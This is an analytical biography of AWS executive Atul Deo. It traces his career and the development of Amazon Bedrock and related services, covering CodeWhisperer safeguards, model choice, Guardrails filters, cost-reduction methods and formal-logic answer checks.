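# Atul Deo and the building of Amazon Bedrock

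## From software developer to AWS product director, up to 2022

Atul Deo is a product executive at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, which rents computing power and software services to other organisations. He became general manager of Amazon Bedrock and one of its public spokesmen. Companies use Bedrock to access AI models from Amazon and other developers and to build applications with them. Before Bedrock, Deo wrote software, worked on company acquisitions and then joined the AWS group behind a speech transcription service and an early AI coding assistant.

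Bedrock offers foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and customers can adapt to many tasks, from summarising contracts to answering shoppers' questions. Amazon makes the first-party models, at first the Titan family and later Nova, and outside companies make the third-party models. Techstrong AI, introducing an interview with Deo, listed Anthropic, AI21 and Stability AI among the suppliers. In December 2026 customers gained further Bedrock tools for building on Anthropic's Claude, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. Use is usually measured in tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word, and more tokens mean more computing and a bigger bill, as SiliconANGLE's *Exclusive with Amazon Bedrock chief Atul Deo*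 (2025) explains.

### Software, Yahoo and acquisitions

Deo started as a software developer, worked at Yahoo, joined Amazon in 2014 and moved to the AWS machine learning team in 2018. Most of what is public about his early career is in a one-paragraph guest biography on the website of a machine learning podcast, TWIML AI's *Atul Deo*. It is hardly an independent source, since AWS sponsored his episode, TWIML AI's *The Enterprise LLM Landscape with Atul Deo*, and the biography reads like one that a company supplies for its speakers.

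TWIML AI does not name his employer or give dates for his time as a developer, and it says nothing about Yahoo except that he worked there. The technology outlet Voicebot's notes for an interview with Deo, preserved in Chartable's *Amazon Bedrock GM Talks Generative AI Model Choice*, add that he worked in corporate development at both Yahoo and Amazon. Corporate development departments find companies to buy or invest in and negotiate the deals, so on this account Deo left programming for deal-making before he joined Amazon. His title and dates at Yahoo remain unknown.

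His first job at Amazon was in the same line of work. TWIML AI says he "led multiple high-impact acquisitions" but names none of them. Without names, readers can't check how large the deals were, what Amazon did with the companies afterwards or how much of the work was his.

It is equally unclear where he studied and whether he has a degree. Eye on A.I. (2023), another podcast, traces his path from "beginnings in computer science and business", which could mean two degrees, one degree and some work experience, or no degree at all. Neither podcast names a university or a qualification, and AWS gives only his job title when it publishes his writing.

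In 2018 Deo joined the AWS machine learning team as what TWIML AI calls a "product management leader". Product managers decide what a service should do, which customers it is for, and what the engineers should build first; they do not usually write the code or train the models. TWIML AI also credits him with having "helped launch and grow" several AWS services, including Amazon Transcribe, Contact Lens for Amazon Connect and Amazon CodeWhisperer. AWS published dates for all three, which can be used to check how much of that phrase could be literally true of each.

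### Transcribe and Contact Lens

Amazon Transcribe turns recorded speech into text. A programmer stores an audio file on Amazon's servers and sends Transcribe a request with the file's location, its format and the language spoken. Transcribe returns a transcript with a time stamp for every word, so users can search for a phrase and jump to that moment in the recording. AWS opened the service as a preview on 29 November 2017 (*Introducing Amazon Transcribe*, 2017). AWS (2018) made it available to all customers on 4 April 2018 and suggested uses including subtitles, searchable court archives and advertising. For example, a broadcaster could find the right point in a football match to show an advertisement for sports shoes.

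AWS's *Amazon Transcribe Now Generally Available*, by the engineer Randall Hunt, describes two features added between those two dates. Transcribe could now label speakers to show who spoke when, and customers could supply a custom vocabulary of names and technical terms that the software would otherwise transcribe incorrectly. Hunt's example was a school biology class, with words such as "organelle" and "ribosomes". Each word in the output also had a confidence score. AWS charged $0.0004 per second of audio after a free allowance, or about $1.44 an hour.

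According to his biography, Deo moved to the machine learning team in 2018, after AWS had first shown Transcribe to the public. The biography doesn't give the month. If he arrived in the first three months of the year, he could have worked on the April release. If he arrived later, "helped launch" can only refer to what AWS added to Transcribe after that release.

Transcribe did grow a good deal. VentureBeat reported on a version that transcribes live audio as it streams in, whereas the original worked on stored files. AWS's *Document history for Amazon Transcribe* dates support for Hindi, Indian English and Modern Standard Arabic to May 2019, when the software also began writing a spoken "forty-two" as "42". That December, Amazon (2019) announced Transcribe Medical, a real-time version for healthcare providers. The 2019 additions all fall within Deo's time on the team, so for Transcribe,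 "grow" is the safer half of the phrase.

Contact Lens came well after Deo's move. Amazon (2019) announced it on 3 December 2019, and Amazon (2020) released it generally on 23 July 2020. It is a set of features for Amazon Connect, the AWS service on which companies run their call centres. It addresses the problem that a large call centre records far more conversation than its supervisors can listen to.

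The software first transcribes each call and indexes the text. It then estimates the mood of the customer and the employee, and marks features such as long pauses or people talking over each other. A supervisor can search for every call in which a customer asked to cancel a subscription, for example, or every call that ended badly. Supervisors can also define categories, such as calls that mention a competitor or that should contain a legally required disclosure, and let the software sort calls into them. The 2020 release could remove names, addresses and social security numbers from recordings and transcripts. In an example from SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches AI-powered Contact Lens analytics features for contact centers* (2020), customers call to complain that the price on a website differs from the price in a promotional email, and the software helps the company find out sooner.

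Customers used it at scale. Intuit, the tax and accounting software company, told Amazon that it had drawn on more than 200 million minutes of customer conversations. In December 2019 Amazon promised to add alerts during live calls by the middle of 2020 so that supervisors could step in, but by July 2020 Amazon had pushed the date back to late 2020.

Neither press release mentions Deo. Larry Augustin, the AWS vice president for productivity applications, speaks for the product in both, and in the second he describes it as a combination of existing AWS capabilities (storage, transcription, language processing and search) for people with no machine learning skills. According to the Voicebot notes, Deo worked on Connect as a whole, while the TWIML AI biography more narrowly credits him with Contact Lens. The narrower claim is the more cautious one to accept. It is compatible with the dates,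 but the launch material doesn't show what he did.

### CodeWhisperer and its three safeguards

The evidence is better for CodeWhisperer, because Deo co-wrote the AWS post that explained it to customers, *Introducing Amazon CodeWhisperer, the ML-powered coding companion*. He wrote it with Ankur Desai, a principal product manager, and AWS lists Deo as a director of product management on its AI Services team. AWS unveiled the service in June 2022 at its re:MARS conference in Las Vegas, where vice president Swami Sivasubramanian presented it. GeekWire noted that Microsoft's GitHub had put Copilot, a competing product, on general sale a day earlier.

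CodeWhisperer works inside a programmer's code editor. Older autocomplete tools suggest single words, in effect from a list of what may come next. With CodeWhisperer, the programmer can write a comment in ordinary English, such as "upload a file to S3" (S3 is Amazon's storage service), and the model proposes code to do it, often a complete function. At launch it handled Python, Java and JavaScript. Doug Seven, who was CodeWhisperer's general manager by 2023, explained how it works in Stack Overflow's *Chatting with the GM of CodeWhisperer, an AI-powered pair programmer for AWS* (2023). A small program on the developer's side determines when to offer a suggestion. A large language model, which AWS trained on billions of lines of code, generates the suggestion, which has to arrive in under a second, before the programmer types past it.

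Desai and Deo wrote that the accuracy of such a model is "directly proportional to the size of the training data". That can't be literally true, because accuracy has an upper limit, but the rest of their argument relies only on the looser point that a model needs a great deal of public code to be useful. Public code also contains security holes, licensed work and prejudices, all of which a model can pick up. The post offers a separate safeguard for each.

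When a programmer chooses "Run Security Scan", CodeWhisperer examines the project's code, including anything the programmer wrote by hand, and displays the weaknesses it finds. The example in the post is a possible resource leak, where a program opens something such as a file or a network connection and never closes it. As Desai and Deo describe it, the scan runs on request. It does not stop the model from suggesting insecure code, so its value depends on programmers remembering to use it and acting on the results.

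The reference tracker is about ownership. Open-source code is free to use, but under licences that set conditions, for instance that anyone who copies the code must keep the original author's notice. A model that has learned from such code may occasionally reproduce a recognisable piece of it, and the programmer who accepts the suggestion would have no idea that any conditions applied. The tracker works in this order:

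1. The model generates a suggestion, and the tracker checks it for similarity to particular code in the training data.
2. If it finds a close match, a notice appears beside the suggestion, with the licence and the repository (the online project) that the matching code comes from.
3. The programmer decides whether to use the code and whether to credit the source.
4. If the programmer accepts, CodeWhisperer records the acceptance and the licence in a log for later review.

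Desai and Deo call such matches very rare but give no figure. Still, AWS seems to have taken the tracker seriously enough to hold the product back for it. Seven told Stack Overflow in October 2023 that CodeWhisperer supported 15 programming languages, and that until that week ten of them had received only single-line suggestions. AWS had deliberately limited the length until it trusted the tracker to recognise open-source code in each language. Five of the ten (SQL, Kotlin, Go, Rust and PHP) had just started getting suggestions of whole functions. The limit made sense because a short suggestion is less likely to reproduce a distinctive piece of someone's work, but it weakened the product in those languages for more than a year after the first preview.

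The bias filter is meant to detect biased suggestions and discard them before the programmer sees them. Desai and Deo give the example of recruiting software that draws up a shortlist and needs a rule for breaking ties between candidates. A model that has absorbed common stereotypes might write a rule that favors people on improper grounds. The post claims only that the filter catches "obvious bias", and it gives no test results. Programmers could read a licence notice and disagree with it, but they never saw the suggestions the filter discarded, so they had little means of telling whether it removed too much or too little.

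The launch post was jointly written, so it cannot show how far these safeguards were Deo's own idea. Many people worked on CodeWhisperer. CRN's *AWS Loses Generative AI GM And Amazon Bedrock Leader* credits another AWS executive, Vasi Philomin, with pioneering it, and in Amazon Science's *AWS CodeWhisperer creates computer code from natural language*, Bing Xiang, a director of applied science at the company's AI Labs, explains its purpose. The post does show that Deo was a director of product management by mid-2022 and that AWS chose him as one of two people to explain the service in public.

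Seven joined AWS a few months after that first preview, which was open only to people who signed up. The service moved to a public preview in November 2022 and to general release in April 2023. Seven called it the company's "very first generative AI product", meaning software that produces new material, here code, instead of sorting or transcribing what already exists. His team worked closely with the Bedrock team, especially on the science, and Deo was running Bedrock by the time Seven gave that interview.

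## Launching Bedrock and arguing for a choice of models, 2023–2024

AWS announced Bedrock in April 2023, in a blog post that also announced the general release of CodeWhisperer. Swami Sivasubramanian, the vice president who had presented CodeWhisperer the year before, wrote the post. He said customers had trouble finding a foundation model that suited them, did not want to manage large clusters of computers to run one, and wanted to adapt a model to their own data without losing control of that data. AWS would therefore run the models on its own machines, and customers would reach them through an API, a standard way for one program to send requests to another.

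At first only selected customers could try Bedrock. They could choose from Jurassic-2 from AI21 Labs, Claude from Anthropic, the image generator Stable Diffusion from Stability AI, and Amazon's Titan. Titan then consisted of two models, one that wrote and summarised text and one that converted text into numbers for search.

AWS opened Bedrock to all customers in September 2023, after adding models from Cohere. Amazon's Titan model for generating text stayed in preview, so for the first weeks of general release, every generally available model on Bedrock that could generate text came from another company.

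Amazon had made its Titan text models generally available by November 2023, when it also announced tools for connecting models to a company's documents and for building agents. An agent is software in which a model plans and carries out several steps, such as checking stock and then placing an order. On 23 April 2024 Amazon made a tool for comparing models and a set of safety filters called Guardrails generally available. It also began to let customers import models they had customised elsewhere, if they used the Llama, Mistral or Flan-T5 designs. Amazon said Bedrock had tens of thousands of customers by then.

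### Calling, adapting and comparing models

In Bedrock's web console, a customer first turns on access to the models it wants. Staff can try each one in a "playground", a page where they type a prompt and read the reply. Once they choose a model, a programmer writes a request with the model's name, the prompt and settings such as the maximum length of the answer and how much randomness to allow. Antje Barth demonstrated such a request in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Is Now Generally Available* (2023) by asking AI21's model for a knock-knock joke.

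Amazon promised to make moving between models "as easy as an API call", which was only partly true in 2023. Programmers could call every model with the same command, but Barth noted that the prompt format varied by developer and model, and that each model had its own settings, though these often overlapped. A programmer who changed models therefore had to rewrite part of the request and probably test the prompts again. This was still much less work than setting up a second model on rented servers.

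AWS charged for text by the token, counting both the prompt and the answer, and charged a price per image. Customers could pay as they went or reserve capacity for a fixed term. AWS said it would not use customers' prompts and answers to improve the service or pass them to the companies that made the models.

A general model knows nothing about a company's internal documents. One remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching relevant documents and giving them to the model so that its answer can draw on them. Bedrock's Knowledge Bases feature automates the work:

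1. The customer tells Bedrock where the documents are.
2. An embedding model, such as Titan's, turns passages of text into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Bedrock stores these in a database designed for searching them.
3. When somebody asks a question, Bedrock looks for the passages that match it best.
4. Bedrock adds those passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from the combined text.

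This searching takes computing power and storage. In April 2024, Amazon announced a new Titan embedding model that it said could cut the storage to as little as a quarter while keeping 97% of the accuracy.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model itself. Bedrock copies the base model and trains the copy on the customer's labelled examples, and only that customer can use the result. Sivasubramanian gave the example of a fashion retailer that supplies its best past taglines with their product descriptions, from which the model learns to write advertisements for a new line of handbags. He said that 20 examples could be enough. RAG is better for facts that change, because the customer can replace a document, while fine-tuning is more useful for teaching a style or a narrow task.

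In *Amazon Bedrock General Manager*, an interview with the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost on the eve of the April 2024 release, Deo said that small companies can keep their training data consistent fairly easily, while a large company's data is more varied and scattered. He also said that startups take more risks and learn faster from their mistakes.

Deo described three ways customers can use Bedrock's evaluation tool to find the best model for a job. They can give several models the same prompts in the console and compare the replies. They can run an automatic test on their own data or on standard industry datasets. They can also ask their own specialists to judge the answers, after which Bedrock produces a report on how the models performed.

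The automatic test suits qualities that software can score, such as accuracy. Human judges are better at assessing qualities such as whether a reply matches the company's voice, and Amazon offered to supply judges to customers who had none to spare. Amazon claimed that the tool cut evaluation from weeks to hours. That may be true of running the test, but a company still has to decide what counts as a good answer, and a high score on a public dataset may be a poor guide to how a model will handle the company's own documents.

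### Who ran Bedrock

Deo was general manager of Bedrock by 31 July 2023, when TWIML AI released an interview with him in an episode sponsored by AWS. His biography does not say when he was appointed or whom he reported to. Its heading gives his title as "General Manager/Director - Amazon Bedrock", while its text calls him general manager of the AWS Machine Learning team. TWIML AI says he "owns product management and engineering for services based on foundation models", so he was now responsible for the engineers' work as well as for deciding what they should build. This was a wider job than his earlier work in product management.

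Several people more senior than Deo also spoke for Bedrock. Sivasubramanian, who announced it, oversaw all of AWS's database, analytics and machine learning services. Bratin Saha, then vice president and general manager of AI and machine learning, discussed Bedrock's new models in SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI and evolving enterprise needs* (2023).

Vasi Philomin, the vice president of generative AI, has the strongest claim to having created Bedrock. CRN calls him one of its creators, says he oversaw Titan, and quotes his LinkedIn profile, where he says he helped "build Amazon Bedrock from the ground up". The profile is his own account, and it overlaps with Deo's biography, since Philomin lists Transcribe, Contact Lens and CodeWhisperer among the services he "launched and/or managed". A vice president and a product director can both work on one service, so the two texts don't contradict each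 other, but neither shows who did what.

Bedrock Science had a separate director, Sherry Marcus, a mathematician who had earlier headed an AI laboratory at the investment company BlackRock, according to her conference biography, Datadog's *Sherry Marcus*.

AWS also put forward people other than Deo to explain the product. For the April 2024 release, he spoke to TMTPost, while Philomin briefed the analyst who wrote SiliconANGLE's *New Amazon Bedrock offerings provide a new way to fast-track generative AI* (2024). These sources support describing Deo as the manager responsible for Bedrock's product and engineering work and as one of several people who argued for it in public, but none credits him with the original idea.

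### The case for many models

Deo argued for a choice of models most directly in his interview with Voicebot. He said that no single model would be best for everything customers wanted, because they had different uses in mind. AWS therefore did not want to restrict them to Titan.

Bedrock's customers plainly needed more than one kind of model. In April 2024 the New York Stock Exchange was using Bedrock to turn thousands of pages of regulations into readable answers, and the advertising group Dentsu was using it to make product pictures, which a text-only model can't do. It is less clear that one company needs several text models, since the best one may be best at most tasks. The evidence that it does was mainly testimony from companies such as Salesforce, which told Amazon that it wanted to evaluate "all possible foundation models" for its customers' needs.

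When TMTPost asked Deo which model was the most popular, he said AWS would not disclose how individual suppliers were doing and that it was too early to identify which models were widely used. Amazon evidently knew something about demand by then. When it announced a second investment in Anthropic later in 2024, it said the "rapid adoption" of Claude on AWS had underpinned their agreement of September 2023, seven months before Deo's interview. This suggests that demand was less evenly spread than his answer implied, but it doesn't show that he was wrong, because a model can spread quickly without being the most popular.

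One of Deo's customer examples also needs correcting. According to TMTPost's edited transcript, he said Netsmart, which makes health records software, had already cut the time spent managing patients' records by 50%. In its announcement the next day, Amazon said only that Netsmart aimed to cut it by "up to 50%".

Sivasubramanian, Saha and Philomin also argued for choice, so it was company policy more than a personal view of Deo's. It suited AWS's business too, because AWS earns money when a customer runs any model on Bedrock, whoever made it, and its own text model was still in preview at the general release. Constellation Research's *Amazon Bedrock gets custom model import, evaluation tools, new Titan models* (2024) describes the strategy as a bet that companies would use several models and need a neutral platform to manage them. The argument for choice can still be right, but a company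 with AWS's business would make it whether or not most customers needed choice, so AWS's enthusiasm is weak evidence for it.

The choice of models had limits. In April 2024 Bedrock offered models from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral AI, Stability AI and Amazon, but not from Google or OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A customer who wanted to compare Claude with OpenAI's best model had to go outside Bedrock to use the latter. AWS has since filled part of the gap by adding OpenAI models. *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS post on the website of a Hong Kong college, HKU SPACE AI Hub, covers their use in India.

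### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon also invested in Anthropic, one of Bedrock's model suppliers. On 25 September 2023, the month of Bedrock's general release, it agreed to buy a minority stake for $1.25 billion, with an option to invest $2.75 billion more, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. In return, Anthropic chose AWS as its main cloud provider and agreed to train future models on Amazon's chips. Amazon said AWS customers would get early access, through Bedrock, to features for customising Claude.

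By November 2026 Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and held 14.6% of the company, a stake worth about $161 billion at the IPO price, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic had also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. Amazon therefore gains from Claude's success because it keeps a fee on sales through its cloud, rents computing power to Anthropic, and owns part of the company. It doesn't gain as an owner when a customer picks a model from a developer it hasn't invested in.

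In January 2025, the FTC, the US competition regulator, published staff findings on partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers. Its staff described the cloud companies as investors, intermediaries and competitors at once, and asked how they might steer customers towards their own models and away from other companies' models, including their partners'. The staff left that question for future work and did not find that Amazon had steered customers this way.

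Amazon has a reason to steer customers away from Claude, because it has its own models, and a reason to steer them towards it, because it owns shares in Anthropic. Claude is available on all three major clouds, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* (2026), so customers who distrust AWS's advice can buy it elsewhere. The evidence supports the claim that Bedrock offers models from many suppliers, but not the claim that AWS is neutral among them.

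### Why Amazon built its own

Deo explained Amazon's decision to build its own Titan models, even though outside companies supplied good ones, as a matter of customer service. If a company deploying a chatbot kept getting inaccurate answers, AWS would have to depend entirely on a partner to fix the problem unless it had its own model. Having built one from scratch, he told Voicebot, AWS could "roll up our sleeves and actually fix that issue ourselves". He made much the same point to TMTPost.

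The reasoning holds for customers who use Titan. It applies much less to a customer who has a problem with Claude, because AWS can't retrain Anthropic's model. That customer would have to wait for Anthropic to fix it or move to Titan, which helps only if Titan is good enough at the task. By Deo's own argument for choice, the customer could also simply switch to any other model on the list. His chatbot example was hypothetical, and he did not name a customer whose problem AWS had solved by repairing Titan.

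The argument that a company learns by building is stronger, but at least one cloud company expected to learn the "art" of refining models faster by working with a partner. The FTC's staff, who withheld the company's name, quote an internal document in which it also worried about waiting for its own models to mature.

One firm benefit of Titan for customers was Amazon's promise to cover them against claims that its generally available Titan models, or their output, infringed copyright. AWS also had commercial reasons to offer Titan, since it was exclusive to Bedrock and a company with its own model is less exposed if a supplier raises its prices or leaves.

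### Guardrails, false answers and watermarks

Offering models from many developers created a safety problem, because each model came with its own built-in protections. If a company changed models, its chatbot could start discussing topics it had previously refused to discuss. Bedrock Guardrails addresses this with configurable filters that check both the user's question and the model's answer. A customer can apply the same settings to any language model on the service.

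The preview of November 2023 had two kinds of filter. Customers could describe a forbidden topic in ordinary language, so that a bank, for instance, could stop its assistant from giving investment advice. They could also set how strictly to filter hate speech, insults, sexual language and violence. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock is generally available* (2024) lists what the company had added by 23 April 2024:

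- a filter for misconduct, including criminal activity;
- a filter for prompt attacks, in which a user tries to talk the model out of its rules or somebody hides instructions in the text it reads;
- lists of words to block;
- a filter for sensitive information, which could reject a question that contained personal details or remove confidential ones from an answer.

At that point Guardrails worked only in English and in two of AWS's regions, both in the United States.

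Amazon said Guardrails could help block "up to 85%" of harmful content on top of the models' own protections. That figure is a best case, and in the announcement Amazon did not describe the test or say how often the filters blocked harmless text. In Futurum Group's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock Show AWS Gets Generative AI*, an analyst rated the preview above Microsoft's and Google's filters, arguing that it prevented harmful output while theirs mostly detected it. The difference is smaller than that suggests, since Guardrails must also detect harmful text before blocking it. Futurum disclosed that it works, or has worked, with companies named in the article.

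That July, SiliconANGLE's *Amazon updates its commitment to responsible use of generative AI* (2024) interviewed Anubhav Mishra, the product manager for Guardrails, about hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things fluently. Mishra explained that a language model predicts the next token and sometimes predicts wrongly. Giving it the right documents does not fully prevent this, because it can mix up facts from different passages or add something from its training.

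When TMTPost suggested to Deo in April that RAG alone could not solve hallucination, he agreed that AWS could reduce the problem but not eliminate it. He expected further research to help. In July 2024, AWS added a check to Guardrails that tests whether the source documents support an answer and whether the answer is relevant to the question. AWS claimed that the check caught more than 75% of hallucinated answers in RAG and summarising tasks. It later added Automated Reasoning checks, which test answers against rules written in formal logic.

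Sebastian Gehrmann, head of responsible AI in the office of Bloomberg's chief technology officer, discussed in TWIML's *RAG Risks* (2025) how RAG can also make a model's output less safe, contrary to what many people expect. He was concerned about harmful answers as well as inaccurate ones. A company that adopts RAG to improve accuracy therefore still needs to test for safety separately.

When TMTPost asked what AWS was doing about AI ethics, Deo gave the example of Titan Image Generator, which puts an invisible watermark in every picture it makes. He said this helps customers determine whether AI generated an image. Amazon designed the watermark to resist alteration and supplied a way to check for it. The check detects only Titan's watermark, so a picture without one could be a photograph or the work of any other image generator.

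## Deo on costs, agents and checking answers in 2025

In July 2025 SiliconANGLE published two interviews with Deo, calling him director of product for Bedrock in one and head of Bedrock and generative AI in the other. He said that models were improving every few weeks, but that customers would not deploy them "unless the economics pencil out". He gave no figures and named no customer who had rejected a model because of its price. Still, his general point is hard to dispute when a service charges by the token. If a chatbot's replies cost two cents each, a trial with 1,000 replies costs $20, but a million replies cost $20,000.

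The longer article mixes Deo's words with the reporter's explanations. Some of its boldest claims, including a figure of 99.9% for Bedrock's answer checker, are the reporter's.

### Four ways to cut the bill

Deo listed prompt caching, prompt routing, batch processing and distillation as ways to reduce the cost of inference. Each suits a particular pattern of use, and the percentage savings AWS advertises for them are best cases.

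Prompt caching helps when many prompts begin with the same long text, such as a chatbot's instructions or a contract that users ask about. Normally the model processes that text again for every request. With caching, Bedrock saves the model's internal state after processing the repeated text, and the next request starts from there. The repeated text has to come first and match exactly. Bedrock discards the saved state after a period without use, often five minutes, according to AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference*.

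AWS claims in *Effectively use prompt caching on Amazon Bedrock* that prompt caching cuts costs by up to 90%. Customers pay a lower rate for stored text when they reuse it, though SiliconANGLE reported that they don't pay for it again. If a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 9,000 are cached and cost a tenth of the normal price, those 9,000 cost as much as 900 ordinary tokens. With the 1,000 new tokens, the customer pays for the equivalent of 1,900 tokens instead of 10,000, a saving of 81%.

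For some models, AWS also charges extra to store the text. The charge for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock is 1.25 times the normal rate, so the first request in this example would cost as much as 12,250 ordinary tokens. Caching would cut the input bill by about 71% over ten requests in quick succession, but raise it by 22.5% if every request arrived after the stored text had expired. The discount doesn't apply to the tokens in the answer, so the total bill falls by a smaller percentage than the input bill.

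Prompt routing sends easy questions to a cheaper model and hard ones to a more capable model. It became generally available in April 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing is now generally available*, 2025). The customer chooses two models from one family, such as two versions of Claude, and makes one the default. For each prompt, Bedrock predicts how good each model's answer would be and switches from the default only if the predicted difference exceeds a margin the customer has set.

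AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing* page claims savings of up to 30% with no loss of accuracy. That is an ambitious claim, because the router has to choose a model before either one has answered. AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* warns that the router works best in English, may choose poorly for specialised tasks and can't learn from how well earlier answers served the customer. The router also works only within one model family, so it can't send easy questions from Claude to a cheaper Amazon model. This limits its value to customers who chose Bedrock because it offers models from different developers.

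Batch processing is for work that can wait, such as sorting a million old customer reviews. A company submits the prompts in files and collects the answers later, typically within 24 hours. For selected models this costs half the normal price, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock offers select FMs for batch inference* (2024). Bedrock handles each prompt separately in this mode and doesn't let the model use tools, as AWS's *Process multiple prompts with batch inference* explains, so batch processing is unsuitable for agents. Customers also can't combine it with caching.

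Deo gave the most detail about distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces example answers that Bedrock uses to train a smaller "student" model for one job. As he described it in SiliconANGLE's *Model mashups and AI agents* (2025), the process works like this:

1. The customer supplies 30 or 40 prompts that are typical of the job.
2. Bedrock generates about ten times as much data from them, which would make 300 or 400 examples. This is synthetic data, meaning that a model wrote it.
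3. The teacher's responses to that data become the training material.
4. Bedrock trains the student on them, which makes it "more targeted and focused".

His numbers are best read as an illustration. AWS's *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock* allows up to 15,000 pairs of prompts and answers, and AWS's *Prepare your training datasets for distillation* recommends at least 100 when a customer takes them from records of earlier use. Ten times as much data may not contain ten times as much variety. If none of the 40 prompts covers an unusual kind of refund, the generated ones may not either. The student may also copy the teacher's mistakes.

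AWS claimed in *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now generally available* (2025) that distilled models cost up to 75% less than the originals and lost less than 2% of their accuracy on tasks such as RAG. Customers pay for the extra answers the original model generates to train the smaller one, so distillation makes most sense for a narrow task they will repeat many times.

Deo also partly credited Amazon's own chips for lower prices, calling custom silicon "how we bend the curve". He told SiliconANGLE that Amazon had trained its newest Nova models entirely on its Trainium 2 chips, but did not say how much cheaper that had made the models.

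### Agents and the one-person company

Agents make costs harder to predict, because a single task can involve dozens of calls to a model. They also make caching more useful, because an agent often sends the same instructions and tool descriptions with every call.

Deo expected customers to use several models in the same workflow "more and more often". He compared a group of agents to a project team in which "each agent has a role", such as HR, finance or engineering. SiliconANGLE's reporter gave the example of a property sale, in which one of Anthropic's models does the difficult reasoning, Amazon's cheaper Nova Lite checks forms, and a third model specialises in property law. Bedrock already had a feature for dividing work among agents in this way.

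Deo cited RAG as a precedent for combining models, since it had always needed one model to search and another to write the answer. Those two models do different jobs, though, so RAG is a weak guide to combining several models that all write text. Cost is a better argument for combining them, because a cheap model may be good enough for most of the steps. The risk is that mistakes accumulate. If each of five steps goes right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole process goes right only about 77% of the time.

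Deo said a mortgage startup was using Bedrock agents to collect documents, check them for errors and guide borrowers through approval "in days instead of weeks". The article also describes property firms cutting the time a sale takes from three months to two weeks. It names none of these companies, so readers can't check how much time the agents saved.

To give agents access to a company's data, Deo favoured the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect them to data and tools. He called it "USB-C for AI", after the plug that fits many devices, and gave SiliconANGLE two reasons for liking it. First, an agent can discover data sources while it is working, so programmers don't have to connect each one beforehand. Second, MCP can keep track of what has already happened, whereas an ordinary API usually handles each request separately. An agent halfway through a mortgage application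 could therefore continue without resending the whole history.

He added that MCP "can be secure", and he was right to qualify the claim. A standard protocol makes it easier to connect an agent to the payroll system, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent should be allowed to change salaries.

Deo's boldest forecast was of "multibillion-dollar companies powered by a single individual", which he called "a matter of when, not if". The reporter explained that AWS's tools now handle infrastructure, programming syntax and even the links between business processes. Deo gave no date, so the forecast can't be proved wrong. It is also unclear whether he meant a company with one founder, which would be nothing new, or one with no other staff. A company with no other staff would be remarkable, but its owner would still be responsible for every mistake the agents made. AWS has a commercial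 interest in the idea because it sells the tools such a company would need.

### How Automated Reasoning checks work

Companies that want agents to handle loans or health records need a way to catch false answers. The Automated Reasoning checks in Guardrails, which use formal logic to do this, were still in preview at the time of the interviews. They became generally available a few weeks later, on 6 August 2025, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025).

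AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses the example of parental leave:

1. The customer uploads a policy document, such as a staff handbook. A language model picks out the variables, such as whether an employee is full-time and how many months they have worked, and writes rules that connect them. One rule is that anyone who is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave.
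2. The customer reviews the rules, tries them on sample questions and corrects them.
3. A full-time employee who has worked for 18 months asks a chatbot whether she can take leave, and it answers yes.
4. Several language models separately translate this exchange into logic. The facts are that she is full-time and has worked for 18 months, and the claim is that she is eligible.
5. Bedrock compares the translations. If too few of them agree, it reports that the text is ambiguous.
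6. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, tests the claim against the rules.

The solver in effect looks for a case where all the rules and facts hold but the claim is false. If no such case exists, it has proved the claim, and the result is "valid". If the claim can't be true, the result is "invalid". If the claim could be true or false, the result is "satisfiable", and Bedrock supplies an example of each. A fourth result, "impossible", means the facts contradict the rules or the rules contradict one another.

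*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, mostly AWS researchers, shows why this can be better than asking another model to check the answer. In the paper's example, a senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot tells her she doesn't have enough. The low-season fee is $37.50. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, she would pay $35.75, so the chatbot seems to be right.

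But the park also sells credits for 60 cents each, and each one pays for a dollar of the fee. Using them reduces her discount to 25%, which raises the fee before tax to about $38.13, but she can cover $15 of that with credits that cost her $9. Her total after tax is about $35.34, so she can get in. The researchers asked two Claude models to check the chatbot's answer, and both approved it. One of them calculated only the first price and assumed that credits would make the visit more expensive. The solver returned "satisfiable" and displayed the case with credits.

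### Where the translation can fail

Deo presented the checks as an extension of something AWS already did well. "We've used formal methods to validate permissions for years," he told SiliconANGLE, referring to tools that check who can reach which data. The comparison is fair for the solver, but programmers write access permissions in a precise computer language, while staff handbooks and chatbot answers are in ordinary English. Language models have to translate this English before the solver can check it, and AWS acknowledges that the translation "may contain errors".

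The handbook itself can be mistranslated into logic. A rule that people with more than a year's service get parental leave implies in everyday English that newer staff don't, but in strict logic it implies nothing about them. If the model writes down only the "if" and not the "only if", a chatbot's promise of leave to somebody after three months will be labelled "satisfiable" instead of "invalid".

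Exceptions also cause errors. An and colleagues tested the software on Ryanair's refund policy, which starts by saying that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later. The software turned the general statement into a rule without the exceptions. When a chatbot correctly said that a passenger who was denied boarding could have a refund, the software returned "impossible" because two of the rules contradicted each other. The contradiction exposed this mistake, but a missing exception could go unnoticed if it caused no contradiction.

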